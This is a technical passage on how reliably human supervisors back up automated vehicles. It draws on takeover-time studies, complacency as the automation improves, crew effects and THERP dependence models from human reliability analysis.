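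Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, provide the numbers for a worked budget. Twenty people supervised a simulated car on bends at about 18 mph, in 192 short trials each. In every trial the steering developed an error, in some too small to matter and in others severe enough to need quick action. The drivers left the road on only nine occasions, or 0.25% of trials. They also reacted more slowly when they had longer. For each extra second before the car would leave its lane, they took over 0.64 seconds later and kept only 0.36 seconds as additional margin. Their average margin at takeover was

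margin = 0.33 seconds + 0.36 × time available.

If a car on a motorway bend starts going straight, it reaches the edge of the lane after about √(2Rd)/v, where R is the radius of the bend, d the distance from the car's center to the lane edge, and v the speed. With a radius of 2,000 meters, a lane 3.65 meters wide and a speed of 70 mph, that takes 2.7 seconds. The average driver takes over after 1.4 seconds, which leaves 1.3 seconds before the car reaches the edge. Mole and colleagues count a takeover with less than 0.5 seconds left as too late, so the average driver has a margin of 0.8 seconds. Drivers vary, and roughly 1 failure in 100 is predicted to end outside the lane.

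Mole and colleagues call that a best case, because their participants were expecting failures and had little to distract them. Earlier research on announced takeovers suggests that surprise adds about a second. That is more than the average driver has to spare, and the model predicts that with this delay, over 75% of failures on such bends end outside the lane. The supervisor's reliability as a backup is therefore sensitive to small delays in noticing a failure.

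Lower speed helps here too. At 50 mph the same bend allows 3.8 seconds, 1.1 more than at the higher speed, but the driver reacts about 0.7 seconds later, so the average margin rises only to 1.7 seconds. A one-second delay would then leave 0.7 seconds, just above the limit.

The rate at which people fail to handle silent failures depends heavily on the time budget, so no single rate applies to every case. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, all 32 drivers in a simulator left their lane when a Level 2 system reached its steering limit in a curve. The failure rate in the experiment by Mole and colleagues was 0.25%. Each rate is specific to its speed, curve and type of failure, so an analyst who uses one should check that the time budget matches.

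Average reaction times can also be misleading. In *Modeling driver behavior during automated vehicle platooning failures* (McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021), 64 drivers supervised a car that followed another at 65 mph, one second behind. The lead car either braked or changed lanes to reveal a stalled vehicle. Takeover times did not differ statistically significantly between the half of drivers who received a warning and the half who did not. But the researchers had told everyone to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused, and they describe the result as a best case for silent failures. The analysis also excluded the 11 of 256 drives that ended in crashes, which are the most important data for estimating P(S | A).

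*A Bayesian Regression Analysis of the Effects of Alert Presence* (Alambeigi and McDonald, 2023) reports a similarly designed experiment. The absence of an alert had little practical effect on average takeover time but reduced the minimum time to collision by enough to matter for safety, so drivers who respond only slightly later may still come much closer to a crash.

Data from real roads cannot easily replace these experiments. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that Level 2 drivers often intervene without being asked, so those responses can't be timed from a request. The study instead measures backwards from the moment the automation disengages, which doesn't show how long the driver took to notice a problem.

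How quickly a driver acts depends largely on where their hands are and how the controls work. Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) found that after a silent failure, drivers first steered after 3.7 seconds on average with their hands on the wheel and 8.5 seconds with their hands off. Every hands-on driver acted before the car crossed the lane boundary. Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, warned 30 drivers 5 seconds before a crash site. Those who could take over with the pedals were generally faster than those who had to press a button.

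Shared steering, in which the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel continuously, may also help drivers react faster. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, had 24 drivers supervise a car that silently steered towards a motorcyclist in each automated trial. The drivers reacted faster with shared steering than with a system that switched off when they turned the wheel. Part of the difference may come from the measurement, since the researchers defined the start of a reaction differently for the two systems. But time to collision, which they measured the same way for both, was also longer with shared steering.

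Even a driver who notices in time may be unable to override the automation. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions*, the car also braked for a nonexistent obstacle, and 25 of the 32 drivers failed to override it with the accelerator. Half the drivers had received the kind of information found in a car's manual. The remedy is a control that responds as drivers expect, since warnings and alertness would not have helped much here.

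### Cues from the automation

Supervisors watch the car as well as the road, and a car that drives on smoothly gives them a reason to think that all is well. McDonald and colleagues model how this delays braking. As a car gets closer to an obstacle, the obstacle's image grows, an effect called looming. Drivers in the model respond to the part of the looming that they did not expect, and they brake when the accumulated evidence, E, reaches 1:

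dE/dt = kε(t) − M + noise.

Here ε is the actual looming minus the expected looming, k is the weight drivers give to it, and M is a constant. The best fit to the simulator data had k = 7.7 and M = −0.3. Without noise, if ε stays at 0.2 per second, the evidence reaches 1 after 0.54 seconds. A driver who expects the car to brake by itself will discount some of the looming. If that halves ε, braking starts after 0.93 seconds, even though the driver has been watching the road throughout. Months of uneventful driving may strengthen this expectation.

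Showing drivers what the car intends to do may also strengthen their trust in it. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, some drivers had a display that projected the car's planned path onto the road. When the automation failed, the path ran straight through the hazard. These drivers trusted the car more than drivers without a display, even though they rated their trust after each failure. Other drivers had a display that outlined the objects the car had detected, so a pedestrian without an outline was a sign of trouble. This display improved drivers' awareness of the situation, and drivers with better awareness were more likely to take over. Neither display had a direct effect on takeovers after accounting for awareness. A display should therefore help drivers notice what the car has missed, and its effect on trust is a poor measure of whether it does.

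Supervisors may not know that their attention has slipped. In a simulator study described in Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, drivers rated their awareness higher under automation than when driving manually, but took longer to react to hazards. Asking drivers how alert they feel is therefore a poor way to estimate s_A(x).

Driver monitoring is a better check. A camera can follow the driver's eyes and head, and sensors in the wheel can detect hands. NatCen lists both measures in a review of research on driver assistance. Monitoring reduces the share of demands that arrive while the driver is looking elsewhere, which shortens the average time the driver takes to notice them. It does less to correct misplaced confidence, because a driver who dismisses an approaching obstacle may be looking straight at it. According to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle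 Safety*, a drive can also go from normal to fatal within seconds, so a reminder that follows a long glance away may come after the crash.

The automation's behavior can also help the supervisor. If a car slows for no clear reason before a junction, or wavers between two lane markings, its driver may take hold of the wheel before anything has gone wrong. In the braking model, strange behavior adds to the driver's surprise, so the evidence builds up sooner. Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, found that drivers also put their hands on the wheel sooner when something outside the car suggested that the automation might fail. For these predictable failures, drivers seemed to take over earlier and better with a continuous display of the automation's reliability than with a warning 6 seconds in advance.

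Visible hesitation could in principle make dependence negative, so that the supervisor is more reliable when the automation fails than at other times. Let v be the share of the automation's failures that come with a usable sign, whether hesitation or a warning. Then

P(S | A) = v × P(S | A, sign) + (1 − v) × P(S | A, no sign).

Suppose the supervisor fails after 0.5% of automation failures that come with a sign and 30% of those that don't. If 90% of automation failures come with a sign, P(S | A) is 0.0345, more than three times the overall failure probability of 0.01 in the running example. It falls below 0.01 only if more than 98% come with a sign. A developer who wants credit for hesitation or warnings therefore has to show that silent failures are very rare, not just that drivers respond well to signs. Smoothing out a car's hesitations to make the ride more pleasant could raise P(S | A)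 if the underlying failures remain.

### One organization behind both channels

The company that writes the software usually also trains the safety drivers, sets their shifts and picks the test routes. This shared control is a common cause of failure in the automation and the supervisor.

Companies differ in overall quality, which can make joint failures more frequent than industry averages suggest, even if the automation and the supervisor fail independently within every company. Suppose half of all demands fall to careful companies, whose automation fails with probability 0.00005 and whose supervisors fail with probability 0.005. The other half fall to careless companies, with probabilities of 0.00015 and 0.015. The averages are 0.0001 and 0.01, and multiplying them gives 1 joint failure per million demands, but the actual rate is 1.25 per million. This effect is small, and it disappears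 when an analyst uses a company's own figures rather than industry averages.

A company can also leave both channels unprepared for the same demands, and using its own average figures doesn't remove that effect. If it tests software and trains drivers on the same dry, sunny roads, snow will be new to both. If it schedules night tests at the end of long shifts, drivers will be tired when they supervise in the dark. To capture this, the analyst must sort demands by the company's preparations as well as by road and weather, with classes such as "not covered in training" or "after the sixth hour of a shift". If separate teams chose the software tests and the training scenarios, they would be less likely to overlook the same demands. Shorter night shifts would reduce s(x) where a(x) may be high.

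Planned test failures are another remedy. On a closed track, the company makes the automation fail without telling the driver when. These tests estimate s_A(x) directly and may also improve it. McDonald and colleagues reviewed 83 takeover studies and found that repeated exposure shortened takeover times and lowered crash rates. Practice may also correct excessive trust, since drivers' trust fell after simulated failures in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026).

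The results of such tests need adjusting before they can be used as P(S | A). Drivers who know that a failure is coming may react a second sooner than they would if surprised. Engineers can plan only the failures they have thought of, and on a track they will tend to choose ones that give the driver plenty of time. The results also need weighting by how often real failures occur on each type of demand, as the gap between 2.7 and 63.3 accidents showed.

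### Why a second person is not a third channel

Early test vehicles may carry two people, a safety driver and a colleague who watches the road or a screen. Multiplying the failure probabilities of the automation, driver and colleague assumes that they fail independently. Under that assumption, if each person fails on 1 demand in 100, the product is 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one accident in 100 million demands.

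The colleague faces the same hard demands as the driver. Even if the colleague has a full set of controls, is as capable as the driver, and fails independently of the driver on any given type of demand, both people fail on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the hard demands where the automation has failed. Adding the colleague then cuts accidents from 63.3 to about 44.2 per million demands, a reduction of about 30% rather than the 99% that full independence implies. The product of the three failure probabilities is too low by a factor of more than 4,000.

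In most cars the colleague has no controls and can only speak, which helps the driver notice a hazard but not steer or brake. In the earlier example, half of the supervisor's failures were wrong decisions or late actions, and even a colleague who noticed everything and spoke at once would not prevent those. Speaking also takes time. The average driver has 0.8 seconds to spare on the motorway bend, so the warning comes too late if the colleague notices the drift only when that driver would have reacted anyway and then takes a second to say so.

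Each of the two people may also watch less carefully because the other is there, and a junior colleague may hesitate to contradict an experienced driver. They have probably had the same training and may be equally tired by the end of a shift.

A colleague can help more before a demand arises, by taking over side tasks such as logging faults and by speaking up when the driver looks away for too long. Like driver monitoring, this help lowers the driver's own failure probability, and it doesn't depend on anyone reacting within a second. The fault tree should therefore include the crew as one channel, "crew fails to respond, given that the automation has failed", with a probability estimated from crews working together.

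## Does better automation make the supervisor a weaker backup?

When developers fix faults in the automation, the supervisor has fewer failures to practice on and less reason to watch closely. The supervisor's conditional failure probability may therefore change with every software version. Koopman and Osyk argue that it rises as the software matures, with supervisors stepping in less reliably as failures become rarer. They discuss safety drivers in test vehicles, but suggest a similar analysis for privately owned cars with highly capable automation.

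### Five regions of supervision

Koopman and Osyk divide automated vehicles into five regions, from the least to the most reliable.

1. The automation fails dangerously every few seconds. The supervisor should end the test, and Koopman and Osyk assume that nobody would run such a car on public roads.
2. The automation fails moderately often but works, or fails harmlessly, most of the time. The next failure may be only minutes away, so the supervisor probably stays attentive. The main risks are a badly executed response and, eventually, fatigue.
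3. The automation fails infrequently. The supervisor may lose focus and respond late or wrongly, while failures are still common enough to matter. Koopman and Osyk call this the "valley of degraded supervision" and consider it the most dangerous region.
4. The automation fails very infrequently and detects most of its own failures. Even a fairly disengaged driver may cope, if the warning comes early enough.
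5. The automation essentially never fails. The supervisor is there in case that belief is wrong, and it is hard to know how to assess someone who never has to act.

They illustrate the argument with two hypothetical curves, one for supervisors who remain fairly reliable as failures become rarer and one for supervisors who do not. On part of the second curve, the supervised test car is less safe than an ordinary car with a human driver. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) repeats the relation as a known difficulty when arguing for driver monitoring, but this repetition is not empirical evidence for the curves.

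Developers should not relax supervision as their software matures. Between regions 2 and 3, they probably need to do more to keep supervisors vigilant and trained, which may also cost more. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the accuracy of the AI system they supervise. If the automation fails a tenth as often, looking away for a mile is a tenth as likely to have consequences, so the driver has less reason to keep watching.

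### The condition for rising risk

Koopman and Osyk's argument requires that the supervisor miss a larger fraction of failures as the automation improves, and that this fraction grow fast enough to outweigh the improvement. If only the first is true, region 3 is still safer than region 2.

Let r be the number of automation failures per mile, and h(r) the fraction of them that the supervisor fails to handle, which is P(S | A) for that version of the software. Leaving aside harmful interventions,

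accidents per mile = r × h(r).

Suppose that h grows as a power of r, so that h(r) = k × r^(−g), where k and g are constants. Then

accidents per mile = k × r^(1−g).

If g is 0, the supervisor is unaffected and a tenfold cut in failures gives a tenfold cut in accidents. If g is 0.5, the same cut makes the supervisor 3.2 times as likely to miss each failure, so accidents fall only by a factor of 3.2. If g is 1, the improvement doesn't reduce accidents, and if g is above 1, it increases them. For any two versions, even without assuming a power law, accidents become more frequent only if h grows by a larger factor than r shrinks.

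A g above 1 cannot last, because h cannot exceed 1. An invented case shows the rise and the fall.

| Automation failures per mile | Fraction the supervisor misses | Accidents per mile | Miles per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.00002 | 50,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 33,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.9 | 0.000009 | 111,000 |

From the first version to the second, failures become ten times rarer but the supervisor becomes 15 times as likely to miss one, so g is about 1.2 and accidents rise by half. From the second to the third, failures again become ten times rarer but the supervisor becomes only three times as likely to miss one, so g is about 0.5 and accidents fall by 70%.

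The ceiling on h also limits where the valley can be. Accidents cannot be more frequent than automation failures, so a new version that fails less often than the old version had accidents is safer even if the supervisor misses every failure. Here, that includes any version that fails less often than once every 50,000 miles.

### Older monitoring experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in a flight simulation over four half-hour sessions. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability either stayed constant, at a high or a low level, or switched between the two every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant-reliability group were substantially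 worse at detecting the routine's failures than those in the variable-reliability group.

This experiment is weaker support for Koopman and Osyk than it may seem. It found that people monitored automation less well when its reliability was constant, but it did not show that they did so when its reliability was high. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently regardless of the automation's reliability. This is somewhat reassuring about safety drivers, who have no other duties, but half an hour in a laboratory is a poor guide to how well they will monitor over months of uneventful shifts.

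*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004) comes closer to the claim. Participants monitored a simulated aviation display while flying by hand, and in one of the two experiments they had to notice a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which kept getting worse as they gained experience with highly reliable systems. Trust increased with reliability, and monitoring declined as trust increased.

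How often a supervisor catches a failure also depends on the kind of failure. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) asked 96 people to monitor several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. An update that reduces a car's unnecessary braking, but not its failures to detect pedestrians, could therefore raise h even if the driver watches as carefully as before. However, even the most reliable displays were wrong one time in 20, far more often than a car that drives for weeks without trouble.

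### Rare hazards on the road

More recent experiments provide the numbers needed to calculate g. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed licensed drivers third-of-a-second dashcam clips and asked whether each contained a hazard requiring a response. For 16 drivers, half the clips contained hazards in one session and 4% did in another. For another 32 drivers, the rates were 10% and 1%.

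| Clips with a hazard | Hazards missed | Missed hazards per 1,000 clips |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.2% | 91 |
| 4% | 39.7% | 16 |
| 10% | 36.6% | 37 |
| 1% | 56.9% | 6 |

Drivers missed a larger share of hazards when hazards were rare, as Koopman and Osyk would expect. But g is only about 0.3 for the first pair of conditions and 0.2 for the second, and the number of missed hazards fell by more than 80% in both pairs.

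These experiments don't rule out the valley, because they could not have found it. When hazards went from 10% of clips to 1%, the total could have risen only if drivers had missed more than 366% of them, which is impossible. An experiment can reveal a g above 1 only if drivers miss few hazards at the start. For a tenfold change in failure rate, they must miss fewer than 1 in 10, and measuring so low a rate takes a great many drivers.

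The experiments are more useful for explaining why h rises. When hazards were rarer, drivers could still tell them from harmless scenes about as well, but they needed more evidence before reporting a hazard. False alarms fell from 8.6% at the higher prevalence to 1.4% at the lower. In a supervised car, the same shift would mean fewer needless takeovers and more missed failures.

The effect also depended on feedback. When drivers no longer learned after each clip whether they had been right, they missed 23.6% of common hazards and 26.6% of rare ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A supervisor gets constant feedback, because each time the car handles a hazard, they see that they didn't need to act. Telling drivers about the effect beforehand and urging them to look for rare hazards made no significant difference, so a training session on complacency may not help much.

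In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) combined the same data with danger ratings from 48 other drivers to check whether people overlook only minor hazards. With full feedback, drivers missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often when hazards were rare. The miss rate rose by 12 percentage points for these hazards and by 32 for the least dangerous quarter, but the difference between these increases was not statistically significant.

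Drivers may also respond more slowly when hazards are rarer. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people who heard a warning just as a hazard appeared took an average of 0.28 seconds to respond when every clip contained a hazard, and 1.67 seconds when half did. These results come from two experiments that also differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

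None of these clips involved automation. As automation improves, a supervisor on a busy street still sees plenty of hazards, but hazards that the car doesn't handle become rare. Applying these results to supervisors assumes that people adapt to rare unhandled hazards in the same way as they adapt to rare hazards in general.

### Two weeks with a car that never fails

*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test on driving. Forty-five people supervised a simulated Level 2 car on a city commute, in five 25-minute drives spread over 9 to 13 days. The car drove flawlessly for 22 of them. For the other 23, it reached a limit five times per drive, for instance at a difficult left turn or in heavy rain, and gave them 4 seconds' warning to take over. Near the end of the last drive, the car failed without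 warning in both groups. It did not slow down for a 10 km/h sign and kept going towards a construction barricade. At 30 km/h, it would hit the barricade 5.8 seconds after passing the sign.

| | No earlier limits | Five announced limits per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Acted only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

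Drivers who had never had to take over reacted significantly later than those who had. Their rates of collisions and near-collisions were about twice as high, though counts this small could easily differ by chance. A camera-based monitor warned anyone who looked away for more than 5 seconds at a stretch, but it did not prevent the slower reactions. Both groups had their eyes off the road for about a fifth of the time.

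Some of the difference between the groups may not be due to the limits. Nkusi and colleagues ran the groups as separate studies some months apart, and the group without limits already trusted the car more before the first drive.

If the effect is real, accidents could rise even as the automation's average failure rate falls. Suppose that in a million miles a car reaches 1,000 announced limits, which lead to one accident, and has 100 silent failures. The driver misses 4% of the silent failures, and each miss causes an accident, so there are five accidents in total. An update then removes every announced limit but none of the silent failures, and drivers who no longer have to take over at announced limits miss 9% of the silent failures. The automation's failures fall from 1,100 to 100, but accidents rise from five to nine.

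If the drivers had not changed, the same update would have reduced accidents from five to four. The average fraction missed would still have risen from 0.45% to 4%, because the easy cases were gone. A rising h is therefore not in itself a sign of danger, because total risk rises only if the supervisor gets worse at handling the failures that remain. Nkusi and colleagues recommend that city cars announce possible limits too readily rather than risk continuing without a warning, which would also give drivers regular practice.

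### How long does a failure keep a driver alert?

If each failure makes the supervisor watch more closely for a while, h depends on how long that lasts compared with the gap between failures. The effect seems to be brief. In the Level 3 simulator study *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), drivers' trust dropped after an automation failure but later recovered fully, and their extra monitoring ended with the failure. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar pattern among people checking the work of AI agents. They caught silent defects more often right after a visible failure, but the advantage shrank after an intervening correct interaction.

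A simple model shows what this could mean for total risk. Suppose that failures occur at random, and that each one keeps the driver alert for the next L miles, after which the driver relaxes. The probability that the last failure was more than L miles ago is e^(−rL), so

h(r) = h_alert + (h_relaxed − h_alert) × e^(−rL).

With this formula, there is a range in which fewer failures mean more accidents only if h_relaxed is more than 1 + e², or about 8.4, times h_alert. The ratios in the experiments above are mostly between 2 and 3, which is too low. But where time is short, the ratio can be much higher. On the motorway bend that Mole and colleagues modeled, drivers who expected a failure let the car leave its lane about 1% of the time, and a one-second delay from surprise raised that to over 75%. Taking 0.01 and 0.75 as the two values, and 100 miles for L, gives the following:

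| Automation failures per 1,000 miles | Fraction missed | Missed failures per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.012 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.7 |

Making failures six times rarer quadruples the number that the driver misses, and failures must then become another ten times rarer to bring that number back to where it started. The worst case is a car whose failures are about L miles apart. If alertness lasts only minutes, cars pass this point early in development. By the time a car fails only once in thousands of miles, the driver is already as relaxed as possible, so further improvements reduce accidents in proportion. If drivers relax gradually, over days of use, the worst case occurs in more reliable cars. Trust did build up that slowly in the experiment by Nkusi and colleagues, rising over the five drives.

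The evidence supports the claim that h rises as the automation improves, but it does not show that h rises fast enough to increase total risk. Such an increase is plausible for failures that leave the driver very little time, but it has not been established for supervised cars in general.

### Why the supervisor's failure rate doesn't carry over to the next version

Even if total risk never rises, an analyst who keeps using an old figure for the supervisor will overstate the benefit of every update. Suppose a developer in the invented case measures an h of 0.02 on the first version and applies it to the later ones. The developer would predict one accident in 500,000 miles for the second version and one in 5 million for the third, but the true figures are one in 33,000 and one in 111,000. The error grows from a factor of 15 to 45, even though the original measurement was correct.

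After an update, the analyst also has to wait until drivers' behavior settles before measuring it again, because drivers carry over habits from the old version. In both of Nkusi and colleagues' groups, trust was higher before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first. A test in the first days after an update may therefore record how people supervised the previous software.

Drivers' habits matter most when an update makes the car worse. Suppose drivers are used to the third version, and a faulty release returns the automation to one failure per 1,000 miles, the same rate as the first version. Until they adjust, they will still miss 90% of failures and have an accident about every 1,100 miles. Supervisors of the first version were alert enough to have an accident only every 50,000 miles.

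## How does human reliability analysis put a number on dependence?

A developer who needs a new P(S | A) after every software update will rarely have enough automation failures to measure it. Analysts of nuclear power plants have long had a similar problem, because operators seldom make one serious mistake, let alone two in a row. The basic quantity in their field, human reliability analysis (HRA), is the human error probability (HEP), the probability that a person fails at a defined task when that task is required.

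The best-known HRA method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Swain and Guttmann (1980) described it in a draft of the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the final edition followed in 1983. They address, among other problems, how often a colleague who is supposed to catch a technician's error will miss it.

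Swain and Guttmann preferred to use data to estimate how often a colleague fails after a technician makes an error. Where no data existed, an analyst could judge this conditional probability directly or use Swain and Guttmann's dependence model, which raises the colleague's ordinary failure probability part of the way towards 1.

### Five levels, one formula

Let k be the basic HEP, the probability that a person fails at a task considered in isolation. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with an equation for the probability of failing at the task after an earlier failure. The table applies these equations to the running example, with the automation's failure as the earlier one. In that example, the automation fails with probability 0.0001 and k is 0.01.

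| Level | Equation | Degree of dependence | Conditional failure probability | Demands per joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 1/20 | 0.0595 | 168,000 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 1/7 | 0.151 | 66,000 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 1/2 | 0.505 | 19,800 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write all five as a single formula. With d for the degree of dependence, it is

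P(S | A) = d + (1 − d) × k.

One way to read the formula is that the supervisor is certain to fail in a share d of the automation's failures and fails at the ordinary rate k in the rest. At the low level of dependence, d is 1 in 20. The share d is much like the beta factor that engineers use for pairs of machines.

At any level of dependence above zero, P(S | A) cannot fall below d, however good the supervisor is. Suppose a developer hires supervisors who are ten times as reliable, so that k drops from 0.01 to 0.001. The conditional failure probability falls only from 0.0595 to 0.051 at the low level, and from 0.505 to 0.5005 at the high level. Even a perfect supervisor can cut accidents by a factor of at most 20 at the low level, 7 at the moderate level and 2 at the high level. The choice of level therefore affects the result far more than the estimate of k does, and spending on better supervisors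 barely lowers the calculated failure probability unless it also justifies a lower level.

In the earlier example with ordinary and hard demands, the conditional failure probability was 0.456, which corresponds to a d of 0.45, close to the high level. When the automation's failures also made the supervisor's task harder, the probability rose to 0.633 and d to 0.63. THERP has no level between high and complete. Swain and Guttmann thought adding one would make little difference, and it could change the joint probability by at most a factor of two.

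THERP also has equations for what happens after an earlier success, but they are inconsistent with k if k is the supervisor's overall failure probability. At the high dependence level, the probability of failure after a success is k/2. In the running example, the supervisor would fail on 0.005 of the demands that the automation handles and 0.505 of those where it fails. The average is about 0.005, half the 0.01 that the analyst started with. Swain and Guttmann acknowledged that they had not yet found a model that met certain statistical requirements. An analyst who knows P(S) should use only the equation for an earlier failure and find the probability of failure after a success by subtraction, which here gives 0.00995.

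### Where the weights came from

Swain and Guttmann chose the weights by looking at the joint probabilities they produced. They considered a logarithmic scale, but at the low level it gave two tasks with a basic HEP of 0.003 each a 0.00004 probability of failing together, which they thought unrealistically small. They had also used a scale with equal steps, which put the low level a quarter of the way from k to 1, but dropped it because even low dependence then raised the joint probability too far above that for independent tasks. Weights of about 5%, 15% and 50% gave more believable results for work in nuclear plants, so they adopted these as interim values.

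For a supervisor with a k of 0.01, a judgment of "low dependence" would mean a conditional failure probability of 0.032 on the logarithmic scale, 0.0595 on the adopted scale and 0.26 on the scale with equal steps, so the choice of scale can change the result by a factor of about eight.

The interim values have been in use for more than four decades. According to Yang and Park, they never had a documented technical basis, and analysts still apply them unchanged. The draft handbook does record a rationale, but only that the values are plausible for one industry, which is no reason to expect them to suit drivers.

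Yang and Park set out to estimate the weights from experiments. Let w be the number of trials in which a person failed at the earlier action, and m the number in which the same person failed at both. Then m/w estimates the conditional failure probability, and solving the formula for d gives

d = (m − wk) / (w(1 − k)).

A negative result counts as zero. The data come from student operators who raised the power of a simulated reactor from 2% to 50%. In one pair of actions, students failed at the earlier action in 2 of 15 trials, and in 1 of those 2 they also failed at the later action. With k set to 0.001, d is 0.4995, almost exactly THERP's high level.

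Yang and Park list eight such pairs, with 12 to 16 trials each, and estimate d at about 20% to 100%. They call the analysis preliminary. No pair had more than two joint failures, and one of the estimates of 100% comes from a single trial. For the pair with one joint failure out of two, the 95% confidence interval for the conditional probability is about 1% to 99%. All eight pairs had at least one joint failure. A pair in which students recovered after every earlier failure would have scored zero, so the list is not evidence that dependence is always above the low level.

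The value of k is also a weak point, because every action in the experiment followed others, so Yang and Park could not measure how often students fail at an action in isolation. They instead took 0.001 from SPAR-H, a simplified HRA method. Yang and Park chose students because professionals rarely made errors on the simulator, so k may well be higher for students. If k were 0.1, the lowest of the eight estimates would fall from 20% to 11%.

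In Yang and Park's regression, dependence was lower when the two actions took place in different areas of the display, as one might expect, but unexpectedly higher when they required different kinds of thinking. Yang and Park suggest that such pairs, for instance a diagnosis followed by an action, may be parts of one continuous task. Analysts should therefore be cautious about assuming low dependence just because two tasks look different.

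The same estimator works for drivers. In the simulator experiment by Wang and colleagues, drivers failed to take over in 32 of 218 silent failures. If their k was 0.01, d was 0.138, very close to THERP's moderate level. But anyone who has m and w can estimate P(S | A) without d. The reason to calculate d is to apply the result to supervisors with a different k, which works only if d stays the same.

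### Choosing a level for a driver

Swain and Guttmann give no fixed rules for distinguishing low, moderate and high dependence. They advise analysts to ask how the earlier failure affects the later task, and to raise the level when the two tasks are close in time or space, serve related functions, or are done by people with similar training and status. They also advise choosing the higher level when in doubt between two, and rechecking any pair of tasks whose joint failure probability is suspiciously low.

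One of their examples is a person checking the arithmetic on a tax return. Someone who adds a column from the top, and then checks it by adding from the top again, is likely to repeat a mistake, so dependence is high. Adding from the bottom the second time makes dependence low but not zero, because a badly written 3 may look like an 8 in both directions. After a 24-hour wait, the second attempt at the arithmetic is practically independent, but someone who misread an ambiguous instruction will probably misread it the same way again.

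When a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, several of the guidelines suggest higher dependence between the automation and an attentive safety driver, because the driver must act within seconds of the automation, from the same place and for the same purpose. But this driver looks for hazards without waiting to see what the car does, knows where the software is weak, and has no other task, which all suggest lower dependence. Low dependence is defensible for failures in clear view that leave several seconds to react. Over the full mix of demands, some pedestrians will be hard for both the software and the driver to make out, so an analyst who follows the advice to round up should choose moderate dependence, with a conditional failure probability of 0.151.

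A monitoring user facing a silent failure is in a worse position. Because the user takes cues from the car's behavior, the user's check tends to repeat the car's mistake, like adding from the top twice. No alarm prompts a fresh look, and there is little time for one. High dependence is the natural choice, giving the user a failure probability of 0.505, or complete dependence if the failure leaves less time than anyone needs to react. In the running example, with a demand every 10 miles, an accident then occurs every 660,000 miles with the safety driver and every 198,000 miles with the user under high dependence.

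Experiments only partly support these choices. The drivers studied by Wang and colleagues were monitoring users facing silent failures, yet their results matched the moderate level. In the urban study by Nkusi and colleagues, 2 of the 22 drivers who had never had to take over collided when the car finally failed, a rate between the low and moderate levels. On the motorway bend that Mole and colleagues modeled, surprised drivers would leave the lane more than 75% of the time, well above the high level. The level seems to depend less on who is supervising than on the kind of failure and the time it leaves to respond. An analyst should therefore choose a level for each kind of failure, and replace it with a measured rate wherever a suitable experiment exists. Swain and Guttmann likewise gave data priority over their own model.

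They also bypassed the five levels when an error could give itself away. In one example, a technician who has set up test equipment wrongly goes on to calibrate three instruments with it. If the setup error is large, the technician becomes suspicious at the first instrument 90% of the time and, failing that, at the second 99% of the time. If it is small, the first instrument raises no suspicion and the second does so 90% of the time. A technician who has accepted two odd readings will accept the third. With equal numbers of large and small errors, a wrong setup spoils all three instruments with probability

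0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0505.

Small errors account for 99% of that. An automated car can fail with a swerve that anyone would notice or with a drift that looks like normal driving, and drifts may likewise make up nearly all the failures the supervisor doesn't catch. Assigning the same dependence level to both kinds of failure would hide this difference.

### From levels to causes

Later methods were meant to make the choice less subjective. SPAR-H, which the NRC published in 2005, keeps THERP's equations, but the analyst looks up the dependence level in a table. The level depends on whether the same crew performs both actions, whether the actions are close in time and in the same place, and whether new cues arrive between them. Dependence is complete if the same crew performs both actions close in time and in the same place, and moderate if a different crew performs the second action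 soon after the first.

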